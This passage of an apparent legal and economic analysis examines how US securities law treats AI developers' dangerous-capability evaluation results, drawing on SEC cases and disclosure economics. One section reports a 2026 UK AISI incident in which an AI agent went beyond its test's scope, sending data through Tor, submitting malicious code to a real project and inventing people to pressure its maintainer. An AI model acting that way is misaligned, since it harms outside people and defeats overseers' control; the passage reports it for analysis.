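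| 8 March, a week after the 10-K | Probably no duty until the next 10-Q, unless the developer sells shares first | The developer must correct the 10-K within a reasonable time; buyers in the June offering may still have Section 11 claims |

In the middle row, liability depends on the reason for the change. If a new technique caused it, the developer was right on 2 June, and what it learned a week later does not matter under Section 11. If a grading error caused it, the developer is liable even though nobody had noticed the mistake. Correcting the figure quickly does not remove the developer's liability to people who have already bought, but it stops further buyers from relying on the error.

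Even where the developer has no duty to update, it can't keep presenting the 62% score as its best evidence. If it gets the 74% score on 9 June and publishes only the 62% score in its August 10-Q, it makes a new, misleading statement. Under *Macquarie*, leaving both scores out would usually be safer.

### Who may learn the result first

A company that can lawfully keep a result to itself still can't give it only to favored investors. The SEC's Regulation FD, adopted in 2000, applies when a company's senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, give material information to market professionals or to shareholders likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is intentional, the company must release the information to the public at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, it must do so within 24 hours of a senior official learning of it or by the start of the next day's trading,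 whichever is later.

If the chief executive of Model M's developer tells a fund manager over lunch that a second run went "well past 70", the developer has to publish the information. It doesn't have to publish a result it gives to METR or a government institute for safety work, because the rule doesn't cover those recipients. Business partners that own shares are a harder case, but a confidentiality agreement takes disclosure to them outside the rule. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought Anthropic shares in the November private sale, so Anthropic would be wise to get such an agreement before showing them an unpublished result.

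Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD, and a breach is not by itself fraud under Rule 10b-5. A post on a company's website can count as public disclosure if investors know to look there. A system card could therefore satisfy Regulation FD, but probably not if the company had never told investors that it publishes important results in system cards.

Insiders who know a material result must not trade until it is public. In the classic case, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (2d Cir. 1968), the company drilled a test hole in Ontario in November 1963 and found unusually rich copper and zinc. It kept the find secret so that it could buy the surrounding land cheaply. Several insiders bought shares before the company announced the find the following April. The Second Circuit accepted that the company had a legitimate reason for secrecy, but held that the insiders could not use the information to trade.

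Model M's 74% score could move the company's share price in either direction. Investors might fear a delayed release or see evidence of a more capable product. Testers who know the score can't legally trade on either possibility. The company has the same problem if it wants to issue or buy back shares. Outside evaluators can also break the law if they trade on information they promised to keep confidential.

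Insider trading liability may extend to trades in other companies' shares. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for buying options in a similar company after he learned that Pfizer was about to acquire Medivation. An OpenAI employee who knows the unpublished result of a cyber capability evaluation could likewise face liability for trading shares of Microsoft or a cybersecurity company, even though OpenAI is private.

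Executives often schedule trades in advance under a Rule 10b5-1 plan, which they set up when they have no material nonpublic information. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies considering half-yearly reports to review these plans and their insider trading policies. Many companies let staff trade only for a few weeks after each set of quarterly results, and fewer reports could lengthen the periods in which staff know things the market doesn't.

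### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but a human maintainer refused.

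The agent was trying to solve a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and reports no evidence that they caused real-world harm. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, but Mythos 5 also went beyond the scope in runs where it had the right instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

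AISI published this account on 4 August. AISI (2026) published a second analysis on 23 October, and Anthropic published its own the same day. Anthropic's S-1 became public three days later.

If Anthropic had been a listed company, it would not have had to file an 8-K, because the form's item on cyber incidents concerns a company's own systems. But its 10-Q for the June quarter would have been due around 10 August, and it would have had to consider whether the incident materially changed its risk factors. Given the *Alphabet* ruling, it could not have safely described harmful autonomous action as something that had never happened.

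Anthropic was still private, so anything material about the July test had to be in its registration statement by 18 November. AISI's August report and the October analyses were already part of the total mix of information, so an investor would need to show that Anthropic had left out something important that neither organization had published.

The October analysis shows how later testing can undermine an early explanation. In August AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. If a listed developer had assured investors in August that its model attacked only because it thought the people were fictional, it would then have had to consider whether it needed to correct that statement. AISI had described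 its evidence as mixed and its analysis as ongoing, so its August account did not depend on whether that explanation was right.

### The December 2026 cyber range result

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. This network had no planted route in, unlike the easier one that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

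In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start.

OpenAI has no periodic reports to file. A listed company with the same result would next have to report in its 10-K, due 90 days later, on 1 March. If it sold shares before then, it would have to include the result in the offering documents when the result was material and leaving it out would mislead buyers. AISI had already published the finding, so the company would not necessarily have to include it.

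OpenAI might have nothing to correct. It had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capabilities in September, and AISI considers its result consistent with that rating for both models. The test also doesn't contradict a claim that OpenAI's safeguards work, since AISI had turned them off. The result would matter more to a company that had told investors its models could not attack well-defended networks.

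A carefully worded finding can remain true after such a result. In September the security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in network attack simulations, and the model scored 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the capabilities "we observed" did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That sentence is still true after AISI's result because it describes what Irregular saw. A broader claim such as "GPT-6 Astra cannot break into hardened targets" would now look doubtful, though OpenAI could argue that a network without active defenders is not fully hardened.

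### Why dated statements are safer

Model M's developer could report its first run in several ways. Each becomes more or less risky when a new technique produces the 74%.

| What the developer writes | After the 74% |
| --- | --- |
| "On 12 May, Model M scored 62% with standard prompting and no tools." | Still true |
| "As of 12 May, we had found no method that took Model M above 70%." | Still true, but the developer can't repeat it with a later date |
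| "Model M remains below our 70% threshold." | Investors may argue that it was false from the start, or that it needs an update |
| "We will tell investors if any model crosses our threshold." | The developer has promised the update itself |

The first two statements specify when the developer looked and what it found. OpenAI similarly wrote in August that its "preliminary" evaluations could not rule out the Critical level "at this time". OpenAI could later reach a different judgment without making this one false.

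Dating a statement helps a company only until it repeats the statement. If the developer copies the 62% into a new 10-K, or refers investors to an old system card as evidence that the model is safe, a court may treat it as making the statement again. In 2008 guidance, the SEC said that old material on a company's website is not republished merely because people can still read it, and advised companies to mark such material as historical if its date is not apparent. A developer that edits its cards after release should therefore date each change and keep the old version.

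Many companies add that they have "no obligation to update" their statements. This disclaimer may weaken an investor's argument that the company implied it would keep a statement current, but it does not excuse leaving an error in place after the company discovers it.

This caution puts investors at a disadvantage, because a dated score doesn't show what the developer has learned since. They can't infer from later silence that the next test went well, since the developer may have no duty to speak. A score can also go out of date before the next annual report. Anthropic, for example, assessed three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026.

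## SEC cases over test results and safety claims

The SEC does not appear to have sued any developer over a dangerous capability evaluation. But it has sued companies over recycling tests, emissions audits, drug trials and dam inspections, and these cases give a fairly good idea of how it might read a prospectus that mentions Model M.

In most of the cases, the company settled without admitting or denying the SEC's account. No court tested that account, so a settlement shows what the SEC objected to and what the company would pay to end the dispute, but not that the SEC would have won at trial.

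### Test reports that left something out

Keurig Dr Pepper sells coffee in single-use plastic pods. From 2016 it put tracking chips in some pods and followed them through recycling plants in the United States and Canada. The SEC's *In the Matter of Keurig Dr Pepper Inc* (2024) accepts that the plants could usually sort the pods from other waste. But two recycling companies in the tests told Keurig that collecting pods from households made no financial sense and that they did not intend to accept them. The two companies ran more than a third of the recycling plants in the United States.

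In its 10-Ks for 2019 and 2020, Keurig wrote that it had tested extensively with recycling facilities to validate that its pods "can be effectively recycled". It did not mention that two of its testing partners had objections. The SEC faulted Keurig for citing the tests as proof while omitting those objections, but did not dispute the test data.

Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented in *Not so Fast* (Peirce, 2024). She read Keurig's sentence as a claim that plants could recycle the pods, which the tests supported, not a promise that they would. She argued that a carmaker whose tests show that a sports car reaches 60 miles an hour in 2.9 seconds doesn't mislead by saying so, even if it knows that cautious drivers never push the car that hard. She also pointed out that the order contained no finding that Keurig's statements were material, and warned that companies would have to bury every claim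 under "a mountain of caveats".

Her point about materiality is stronger. The order's closest evidence is a 2016 survey in which some consumers said that environmental concerns affected their choice of coffee machine, and that is weak evidence of what matters to investors. The SEC has a reasonable case on the wording, because readers would assume that the recyclers Keurig had tested with agreed with its conclusion.

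The sports car comparison would not help a developer that had reported only Model M's 62% result, because the developer also had a 74% result from a run that pushed the model harder.

Fiat Chrysler's problem was the narrow scope of its emissions audit. The company audited its diesel cars after US regulators revealed in September 2015 that Volkswagen's diesels contained software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Radical Compliance's *Fiat's Lessons in Audits, Disclosure* (2020) quotes the SEC's finding that the audit looked only for this kind of software and did not fully review whether the cars met the emissions rules. Fiat Chrysler's software suppliers gave "some assurances", but none in writing. The audit team presented its conclusion to the board in slides and wrote no detailed report.

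In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler told investors that a thorough internal review had "confirmed that its diesel engine applications comply with applicable emissions regulations". The SEC's *Fiat Chrysler Agrees to Pay $9.5 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020) faulted the company for not disclosing how narrow the review was. When the company made the statement, federal and Californian regulators had already raised concerns about some of its diesels.

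AI evaluators worry that a model might behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's software did. Suppose a developer searches its transcripts for one sign of this, such as a model writing that it thinks it is being tested, and finds none. If the developer then told investors it had confirmed that its scores were reliable, it would be repeating Fiat Chrysler's mistake of overstating what a limited check had shown.

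#### Choosing the data after seeing the results

Cassava Sciences was testing a drug for Alzheimer's disease on 64 patients. In May 2020 it announced that the trial had missed its main goal, and its shares fell from $7.61 to $1.63 in a day. In September it announced new results in which the drug improved every biological marker measured and appeared to help memory. It then raised more than $260 million.

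The SEC (2024) alleged that a senior executive had produced the improvement in the main memory test by removing 40% of the patients from the analysis. According to the SEC, she already knew who had taken the drug when she dropped the patients with the highest and lowest starting scores, and she kept adjusting the cutoffs until the treated groups seemed to do better than the placebo group.

| Group | Average change in errors, all patients | Average change Cassava reported |
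| --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | 3.4 fewer | 1.5 fewer |
| Lower dose | 2.8 fewer | 5.7 fewer |
| Higher dose | No change | 4.5 fewer |

The placebo group improved most in the full data but least in the reported data. Cassava said in its presentation that it had removed "the most and least impaired subjects", but not that they made up 40% of the total. For a second memory test, the executive picked a new measure after seeing the results. Cassava did not report the two measures it had originally named as key, neither of which showed a clear benefit.

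Cassava also told investors that an "academic lab" had analyzed the biological markers without knowing who had taken the drug. According to the SEC, the scientist who ran the tests had co-invented the drug and was a paid consultant to Cassava, and he had been given enough information to work out which treatment about a third of the patients had received. The SEC accused Cassava and its executives only of negligence, not of an intent to deceive. Clinical Trials Arena reported that Cassava settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

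A developer could easily do the same with an AI evaluation. If Model M solved 74 of the 100 tasks in its biology test, the developer could get the score below 70% by throwing out 14 of the solved tasks as flawed, since 60 out of 86 is 69.8%. A developer should remove tasks that really are flawed, and the safest way is to set the criteria for removing tasks before anyone sees the scores. Failing that, the developer can report the result with and without the removed tasks.

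### Assurances that conflicted with internal findings

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. In November, Boeing's internal safety board concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue" that the company had to fix. Engineers decided to redesign it but thought airlines could keep flying the plane in the meantime.

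According to Cooley PubCo (2022), early drafts of a press release mentioned a software update. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who knew of the safety board's conclusion, suggested removing the reference to the redesign. The final version did not mention MCAS and assured passengers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's shares then rose 4.8%.

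A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths to 346. In April, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the plane's certification. By then he had seen a message in which a Boeing employee wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about MCAS. The SEC (2022) charged Boeing and Muilenburg with negligence. Section 17(a) covered the statements because Boeing had sold bonds several times in 2019 without correcting them.

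Boeing might have argued that "as safe as any airplane" was puffery, or that it was a sincere opinion because the engineers had cleared the fleet to fly. Boeing settled, so no court ruled on either argument. A developer could end up in a similar position if its safety team decides that a model needs better safeguards but can stay on sale while engineers build them. That decision could be reasonable, but a press release the same week calling the model "our safest yet" would need to mention the problem.

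Vale, a Brazilian mining company, had outside certificates to support its safety assurances and said that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. Its dam at Brumadinho collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. The SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) describes the allegation, first made in April 2022, that the dam had failed to meet international safety standards for years while Vale's sustainability reports reassured investors.

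The SEC's complaint against Vale cites a minimum safety factor that works much like a capability threshold. A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it. Vale's own experts had recommended a minimum of 1.3, but the Brumadinho dam had a safety factor of 1.09. The SEC alleged that when one auditor would not certify the dam, Vale turned to another that would. If a developer replaced an evaluator that thought Model M had crossed its threshold, and then cited only the new evaluator's opinion, the SEC could make much the same complaint.

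### AVEO and the regulator's request for another trial

AVEO Pharmaceuticals was developing tivozanib, a drug for kidney cancer. The SEC (2016) alleged that FDA staff were worried about death rates in the drug's first large trial and recommended a second one, and that AVEO concealed this recommendation from investors. Eleven months later the FDA published the recommendation, and AVEO's shares fell 31%.

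The company settled, but its chief financial officer, David Johnston, fought the case, and a jury found him liable for fraud in November 2018. According to the SEC (2019), the court entered final judgment in March 2019, barring him for two years from serving as an officer or director of a public company and ordering him to pay a $120,000 penalty.

In the First Circuit's opinion upholding the verdict, Judge Kayatta (2021) mainly considered whether Johnston had knowingly misled investors about AVEO's talks with the FDA. According to AGG's *A Cautionary Tale for Executives*, Johnston told analysts that another trial was within the "range of possibilities", but gave the impression that the FDA had not formally discussed one with AVEO. The court treated this as a false statement about the past. Calling a second trial "possible" did not help him, because the FDA had already recommended it.

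Suppose the UK AI Security Institute advises a listed developer to run another round of tests before releasing a model. An executive who tells analysts that "further testing is always possible" would be answering as Johnston did.

| Company | Where it made the statements | What the SEC charged | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keurig | 10-Ks | Inaccurate annual reports, which requires neither intent nor negligence | Settled for $1.5 million |
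| Fiat Chrysler | Press release and reports to the SEC | Misleading reports | Settled for $9.5 million |
| Cassava | Press release, 8-K and investor call | Negligent misstatements and misleading reports | Settled for $40 million; two executives paid $260,000 between them |
| Boeing | Press release, analyst call and press conference | Negligence under Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Settled for $200 million; Muilenburg paid $1 million |
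| Vale | Sustainability reports and other disclosures | Fraud and misleading reports | Settled for $55.9 million |
| AVEO | Investor calls and other public statements | Fraud | Company settled for $4 million; jury found Johnston liable |

In four of the six cases, the SEC did not accuse the company of intending to deceive anyone. A private investor suing under Rule 10b-5 over the same facts would have needed more evidence.

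### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds case is probably the most useful for AI developers because the SEC compared the company's public description of its practices with its staff's private assessments, and a judge ruled on the case.

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers had installed. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown.

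Much of the case was about the Security Statement, a page for customers on SolarWinds's website. It said the company followed a government cybersecurity framework, developed software securely, monitored its network, required complex passwords and limited each employee's access to what their job required.

In internal records quoted by the SEC, employees described the company's security quite differently. In a 2018 presentation, Brown said that the current state of security left the company "in a very vulnerable state" for its critical assets. An engineer had warned that someone could use the remote access system to do almost anything without being detected until it was too late. The password "solarwinds123" protected an account on a server that the company used to distribute software. The SEC also alleged that many employees had administrator rights they did not need.

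In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan let one part of the fraud case proceed and dismissed most of the rest. At that stage he had to assume the SEC's factual allegations were true.

| Subject of the claim | Ruling | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Statement | Could proceed | It made specific claims about passwords and access that the internal records contradicted |
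| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | They were too general for investors to rely on |
| Risk factors | Dismissed | They warned about cyberattacks in strong and sufficiently specific terms |
| 8-K announcing the attack | Dismissed | It was a fair account two days after the company learned of the attack |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | These controls cover a company's financial accounting, not its cybersecurity |
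| Disclosure controls | Dismissed | SolarWinds had a system for reporting incidents, and two misjudged incidents did not show that it was defective |

SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement for customers, but anyone, including investors, could read it, so the judge treated it as part of the total mix of information. Brown faced the fraud claims personally, although he did not certify the company's reports. The head of testing at an AI developer could be in the same position after approving a misleading system card.

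#### When staff disagree with the public account

The ruling doesn't require companies to publish every criticism their staff make. Engineers often complain about their own systems, and SolarWinds argued that the SEC was treating isolated lapses as proof that the whole policy was a sham. The judge thought that, at this stage, the SEC had alleged more than that. According to the complaint, the access problems were widespread and lasted for years, and Brown knew about them.

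Suppose Model M's developer writes on its website, "We use the strongest available elicitation in every dangerous capability evaluation." One tester's message that a particular run was rushed would probably not make this statement misleading. But if the head of testing had written in three successive quarterly reviews that the team lacked the time and tools for strong elicitation, investors and the SEC could make an argument like the one that survived in *SolarWinds*. The developer could avoid the problem by describing what it did, for example that it gave the model two hours and a standard set of tools.

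The ruling on risk factors is more encouraging for companies. SolarWinds had warned investors bluntly about the harm hackers could do, and the judge did not require it to list its internal weaknesses as well. Similar reasoning might help Anthropic defend its prospectus, although the Ninth Circuit was less lenient about events that had already happened in its Alphabet and Facebook decisions.

#### How the case ended

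In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. On 20 November 2025 the SEC instead dropped the whole case permanently, and SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing. The SEC called the decision an exercise of its discretion and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

No jury decided whether SolarWinds' Security Statement was false, and no appeals court reviewed the 2024 ruling. Private investors can still cite the ruling in other cases, though another judge may not find it persuasive. Private investors had already sued SolarWinds in Texas and settled for $26 million in 2022, a year before the SEC sued.

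### Disclosure controls

A company's statement can also be wrong because the people who write it don't know what their colleagues have found. The SEC can then charge the company with poor disclosure controls without proving that anything it said was false.

The closest precedent is the SEC's case against First American Financial, a title insurance company. In January 2019 its security staff tested one of its applications and found a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but they did not fix it. In May a journalist told the company that anyone with a web browser could view more than 800 million images, some of which contained Social Security numbers. First American issued a statement and furnished an 8-K, but the executives responsible for them did not know about the January test. In 2021 the company settled an SEC charge over its disclosure controls for about $490,000.

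The SEC later applied the same rule to information with a weaker connection to any public statement. Activision Blizzard, a video game company, paid $35 million in 2023, partly because it had no procedure for collecting and analyzing employees' complaints about workplace misconduct. Peirce dissented and questioned where this reasoning would stop, since almost any fact about a company could be relevant to some disclosure. Her objection is reasonable for workplace complaints but weaker for First American, where the missing test result concerned the flaw the company was describing to investors.

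For Model M, much would depend on why the executives never heard about the 74%. If the developer had a procedure for sending every result above a threshold to its lawyers, and a tester mislabeled this one, *SolarWinds* suggests that a single mistake would not violate the rule. If nobody had told the testers that lawyers might need their results, the developer would look more like First American. Sending the results to lawyers would add little work, because developers already have to bring them to whoever decides on a model's release.

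### The SEC's cases about AI

The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI can do or how much the company uses it.

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that it fed its clients' data into AI that could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC said Delphia had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

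Presto Automation sold voice software that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and its shares traded on Nasdaq. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had not disclosed that it at first relied on another company's speech recognition, and that it later claimed its own product eliminated the need for human order-taking even though workers had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC also charged Presto with poor disclosure controls but imposed no penalty, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances.

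Nate was a private company whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million on that claim while contract workers abroad filled in the orders by hand. These were allegations when the SEC announced them, unlike the findings in a settled order.

None of these cases depended on a difficult technical judgment. A former employee could say whether software or people were taking the orders. A dispute over whether Model M's second run counts, by contrast, would need experts on both sides.

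An evaluation case would also differ because the developer would have understated what its model could do, not overstated it. The legal test is the same, since an understatement can also mislead. But the motive would be harder to explain to a jury. AI companies usually want investors to think their models are powerful, so the SEC would have to show why this one wanted a lower result. The developer might have wanted to stay below the threshold if crossing it would have delayed a release.

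Exaggerating a model's danger would fit the existing cases better. If a developer hinted that its model was too dangerous to release when tests showed it was mediocre, it would be overstating its technology to attract investors, much as Presto did. Critics have long accused AI companies of using warnings as advertising. That accusation would be hard to prove if the company honestly held an alarming opinion, but a false test score would be easier to check.

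### Enforcement under Chairman Atkins

Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, wants the agency to concentrate on fraud that harms investors and to stop making policy through enforcement cases. As a commissioner in the 2000s, he argued that penalties on companies often hurt shareholders who have already lost money through the misconduct. Cornerstone Research and New York University found that SEC actions against public companies fell by about 30% in fiscal year 2025, and the agency had begun nearly all of that year's cases before the previous chairman, Gary Gensler, left in January 2025.

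The SEC is still interested in AI. In February 2025 it created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose priorities include fraud that uses AI, and officials said that year that AI washing was an immediate priority. The unit also prioritizes "fraudulent disclosure" about cybersecurity by public companies. The word "fraudulent" suggests that the SEC is less interested in careless statements than it was under Gensler.

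On this approach, the SEC would probably not bring another case like Keurig, or a disclosure controls case in which nobody lost money. It might well act if a chief executive learned of Model M's 74%, told staff to keep it quiet and sold shares to the public using the 62% figure. Cases in between are harder to predict. In Cassava, the alleged conduct was serious and investors put a lot of money at risk, but the SEC alleged only negligence.

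A chairman's priorities also don't reliably predict whether the SEC will bring cases over test and safety claims. The SEC settled with Fiat Chrysler in 2020 under Jay Clayton, whom President Trump had appointed in his first term. And a developer can't count on today's policy lasting. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could sue over a November 2026 statement in 2031, when there will be a different president and probably a different chairman.

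### What the cases suggest about evaluations

The developers in the right-hand column of this table are hypothetical.

| What the company did | Case | A similar practice in AI evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited its testing partners but omitted their objections | Keurig | Writing that outside evaluators tested a model, but not that they thought it had crossed a threshold |
| Drew a broad conclusion from a narrow test | Fiat Chrysler | Testing only written answers about virology, then describing the overall biological risk as low |
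| Selected data or measures after seeing the results | Cassava | Dropping tasks or runs once the scores are known |
| Concealed the tester's stake in the result | Cassava | Citing an "independent" evaluator that holds shares in the developer |
| Gave assurances after an internal safety finding | Boeing | Calling a model safe while engineers replace a filter that failed |
| Turned to a different auditor to get a certificate | Vale | Replacing an evaluator that disagreed and citing only its successor |
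| Hid a recommendation for more testing | AVEO | Describing testing as complete after an institute has advised another round |
| Described practices that its own staff said it lacked | SolarWinds | Claiming strong elicitation when the testers reported that they had no time for it |
| Kept a test result from the people writing disclosures | First American | Leaving high scores with the testing team |
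| Exaggerated what its technology could do | Presto, Nate | Inflating a danger to make a model look more advanced |

These cases show which statements the SEC might object to better than they show how likely it is to sue, because the SEC chooses its cases and nobody knows how many companies have described their tests just as badly without hearing from it. It usually acted after a crash, a collapsed dam, a hack, a regulator's announcement or some other event had exposed the misstatement. Keurig is the main exception. A misleading evaluation score could easily go unnoticed if the model never causes a problem.

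Penalties are even harder to predict. They ranged from nothing for Presto to $200 million for Boeing, and seem to have depended as much on the company's size and the harm as on what the company said. Even Boeing's penalty is less than 1% of the $22.54 billion in the earlier example of private damages against Anthropic.

Settlements also carry little weight in court, because no judge has decided whether the SEC's reading of the law was right. The Johnston verdict and the *SolarWinds* ruling are more useful there. The outcome of both depended on a specific claim that conflicted with what someone at the company already knew. A lawyer reviewing the Model M prospectus would still want to read the settlements, because changing a sentence before filing takes almost no effort.

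## Whether liability makes developers test less or test better

Most of the companies in the SEC's cases got into trouble over something they knew. Boeing had its safety board's conclusion, AVEO had the FDA's recommendation, and the developer of Model M has the 74% result. Without the second run, 62% would have been the developer's honest best estimate, and it would have had nothing to leave out. Securities law may therefore give developers a reason to test less, but it may also make them test more carefully, because a careful test is the best defense for what they tell investors.

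### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Economists who study disclosure usually start from a result called unraveling, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains. If sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it for free, the best seller will disclose its quality to stand out. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst seller is silent. Buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality, so sellers don't need a law to make them disclose.

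This argument assumes that buyers know the seller has the information. A developer that publishes nothing about biology may have a bad result or no result, and investors usually can't tell which.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied sellers that can test their product for free without buyers knowing. If the seller may keep the result to itself, buyers assume that it ran the free test and would have published a good result. They therefore take silence as a sign of a bad result, so the seller tests and discloses. If the law makes the seller disclose any result it has, a law-abiding seller that says nothing must not have tested. Buyers then no longer take silence as a bad sign, and the seller may prefer not to test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

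An invented example shows the size of the incentive. A developer's shares would sell for $100 if investors knew its model had passed a safety test and $60 if they knew it had failed. The two results are equally likely, so the shares would sell for $80 if nobody had tested the model. Testing costs some developers more than others, and half of all developers test.

If developers can hide bad results, the silent ones include every developer that didn't test and every developer that failed. Twice as many didn't test as failed, so investors pay (2 × $80 + $60) ÷ 3, or about $73, for a silent developer's shares.

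| Rule | Expected price if the developer tests | Expected price if it doesn't | Gain from testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It must disclose any result | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| It may stay silent | $87 | $73 | $13 |

(The gain in the last row is $13.33 before rounding.) Under the rule that allows silence, a developer gains from testing in two ways. It can hide a failure by staying silent, as untested developers do, and it can disclose a pass to avoid the suspicion that falls on developers who report no result.

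*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) found the same two effects in a more general model. In the model, firms gain from testing even when they must disclose the results, because they can adjust their prices, but they always gain more when they may stay silent. Mandatory disclosure therefore leads to fewer tests, but buyers see all the results instead of only the good ones, so either rule can be better for society.

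The second half of that trade may be less bad than it sounds for dangerous capabilities, even though the bad results are the ones that matter. Hidden tests are worth more in AI than in the basic model, provided that the developer acts on them. Firms in the basic model cannot make their products safer, so a hidden bad result helps nobody. An AI developer that secretly learns that its system can help plan an attack can still add filters or delay the release.

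### When the seller already suspects something

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favorable to compulsory disclosure. In that model, sellers who may hide results spend too much finding them, and requiring disclosure benefits society. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that a seller who must disclose investigates exactly when the information is worth its cost. This result assumes that the seller has all the bargaining power and that the buyer and seller start out equally informed.

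Sellers often know more than buyers before any formal investigation. Bar-Gill and Porat describe a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in her house, that there is water under the foundations. If the law makes her disclose any surveyor's report, she may not commission one and may sell the house as if it were average. Sellers who already suspect a problem, and so have the most reason to investigate, are then the least willing to do so.

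US law on lead paint has the same structure. People who sell or rent out homes built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint they know about, but they don't have to test for it.

This version of the problem fits AI developers better than Shavell's does. By the time a developer formally tests Model M on biology, its staff have used the model for months and may have seen it solve problems they thought it couldn't. If they suspect that better prompting would push the score past 70%, they have information that investors lack, and they know which test to avoid running.

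Bar-Gill and Porat propose letting the seller disclose after the contract is final. The seller would have more reason to investigate than if it had to disclose before the sale, and the buyer could still fix any problem the seller found. The rule would suit share sales poorly, because a developer could sell shares and reveal a dangerous result the next day, and a small shareholder, unlike a house buyer, could not fix the problem.

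US securities law is somewhere between the economists' two rules. A listed developer can often stay silent about a result in its 10-K, which preserves some of its incentive to test. If it publishes its good results, the half-truth rule makes it disclose the bad ones as well. In our share-price example, a developer that had run several tests would find it hard to publish only the ones it passed.

Polinsky and Shavell also found that the disclosure rule makes no difference if firms pay for all the harm their products cause, because buyers who know they will be compensated don't need to worry about the risk. Section 11 is also a form of strict liability, but it does not have this effect because it makes a company pay the investors it misled and gives nothing to people harmed by Model M.

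### A condition for testing

A developer that cares only about money should run a test if:

chance of a dangerous finding × harm avoided > cost of the test + added expected liability

"Harm avoided" means harm to the developer, such as lawsuits from victims, lost customers or a government order to withdraw the model. "Added expected liability" is what the developer expects to owe investors because it has the result.

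In an example with invented figures, a test costs $50 million and has a 20% chance of finding something dangerous. If acting on the finding would save the developer $1 billion, the expected saving is $200 million before subtracting the cost of the test.

| Added expected liability | Cost plus liability | Does the developer test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 million | $110 million | Yes |
| $150 million | $200 million | It breaks even |
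| $200 million | $250 million | No |

A developer's expected liability from testing depends partly on how it handles the results. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of producing a dangerous finding, and mishandling that finding would lead to a $1 billion settlement. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance it would mishandle the finding, its expected liability is 20% × 30% × $1 billion, or $60 million. If it is certain to mishandle the finding, the figure is $200 million. A developer with good disclosure controls should therefore be less afraid of testing than one whose lawyers learn about results only after someone sues.

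A developer that publishes the dangerous finding before a share sale will probably owe investors little, but it may sell the shares for less. That loss also belongs on the right-hand side of the condition, and better disclosure controls do not reduce it.

The condition also leaves out harm to everyone else. If acting on the finding would save the public another $5 billion, the test is worth $1.2 billion to the developer and the public together. It should go ahead, but the developer would still skip it at $200 million of added liability.

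### Liability for claims that nobody tested

A developer that doesn't test its model may still want to tell investors that the model is safe, and that statement could expose it to liability. *Omnicare* implies that investors can expect a company to have some basis for such an opinion, and Fiat Chrysler paid a penalty for claiming more than its emissions audit had shown.

Ignorance can protect a developer from private suits over forecasts or under Rule 10b-5, but not from Section 11 claims over a false statement of fact. Directors and underwriters have a weaker defense to those claims if nobody tested, because they must show that they made a reasonable investigation. A developer about to go public therefore has a good reason to test before it makes a factual claim about a model, but it has less reason when it files a 10-K two years later.

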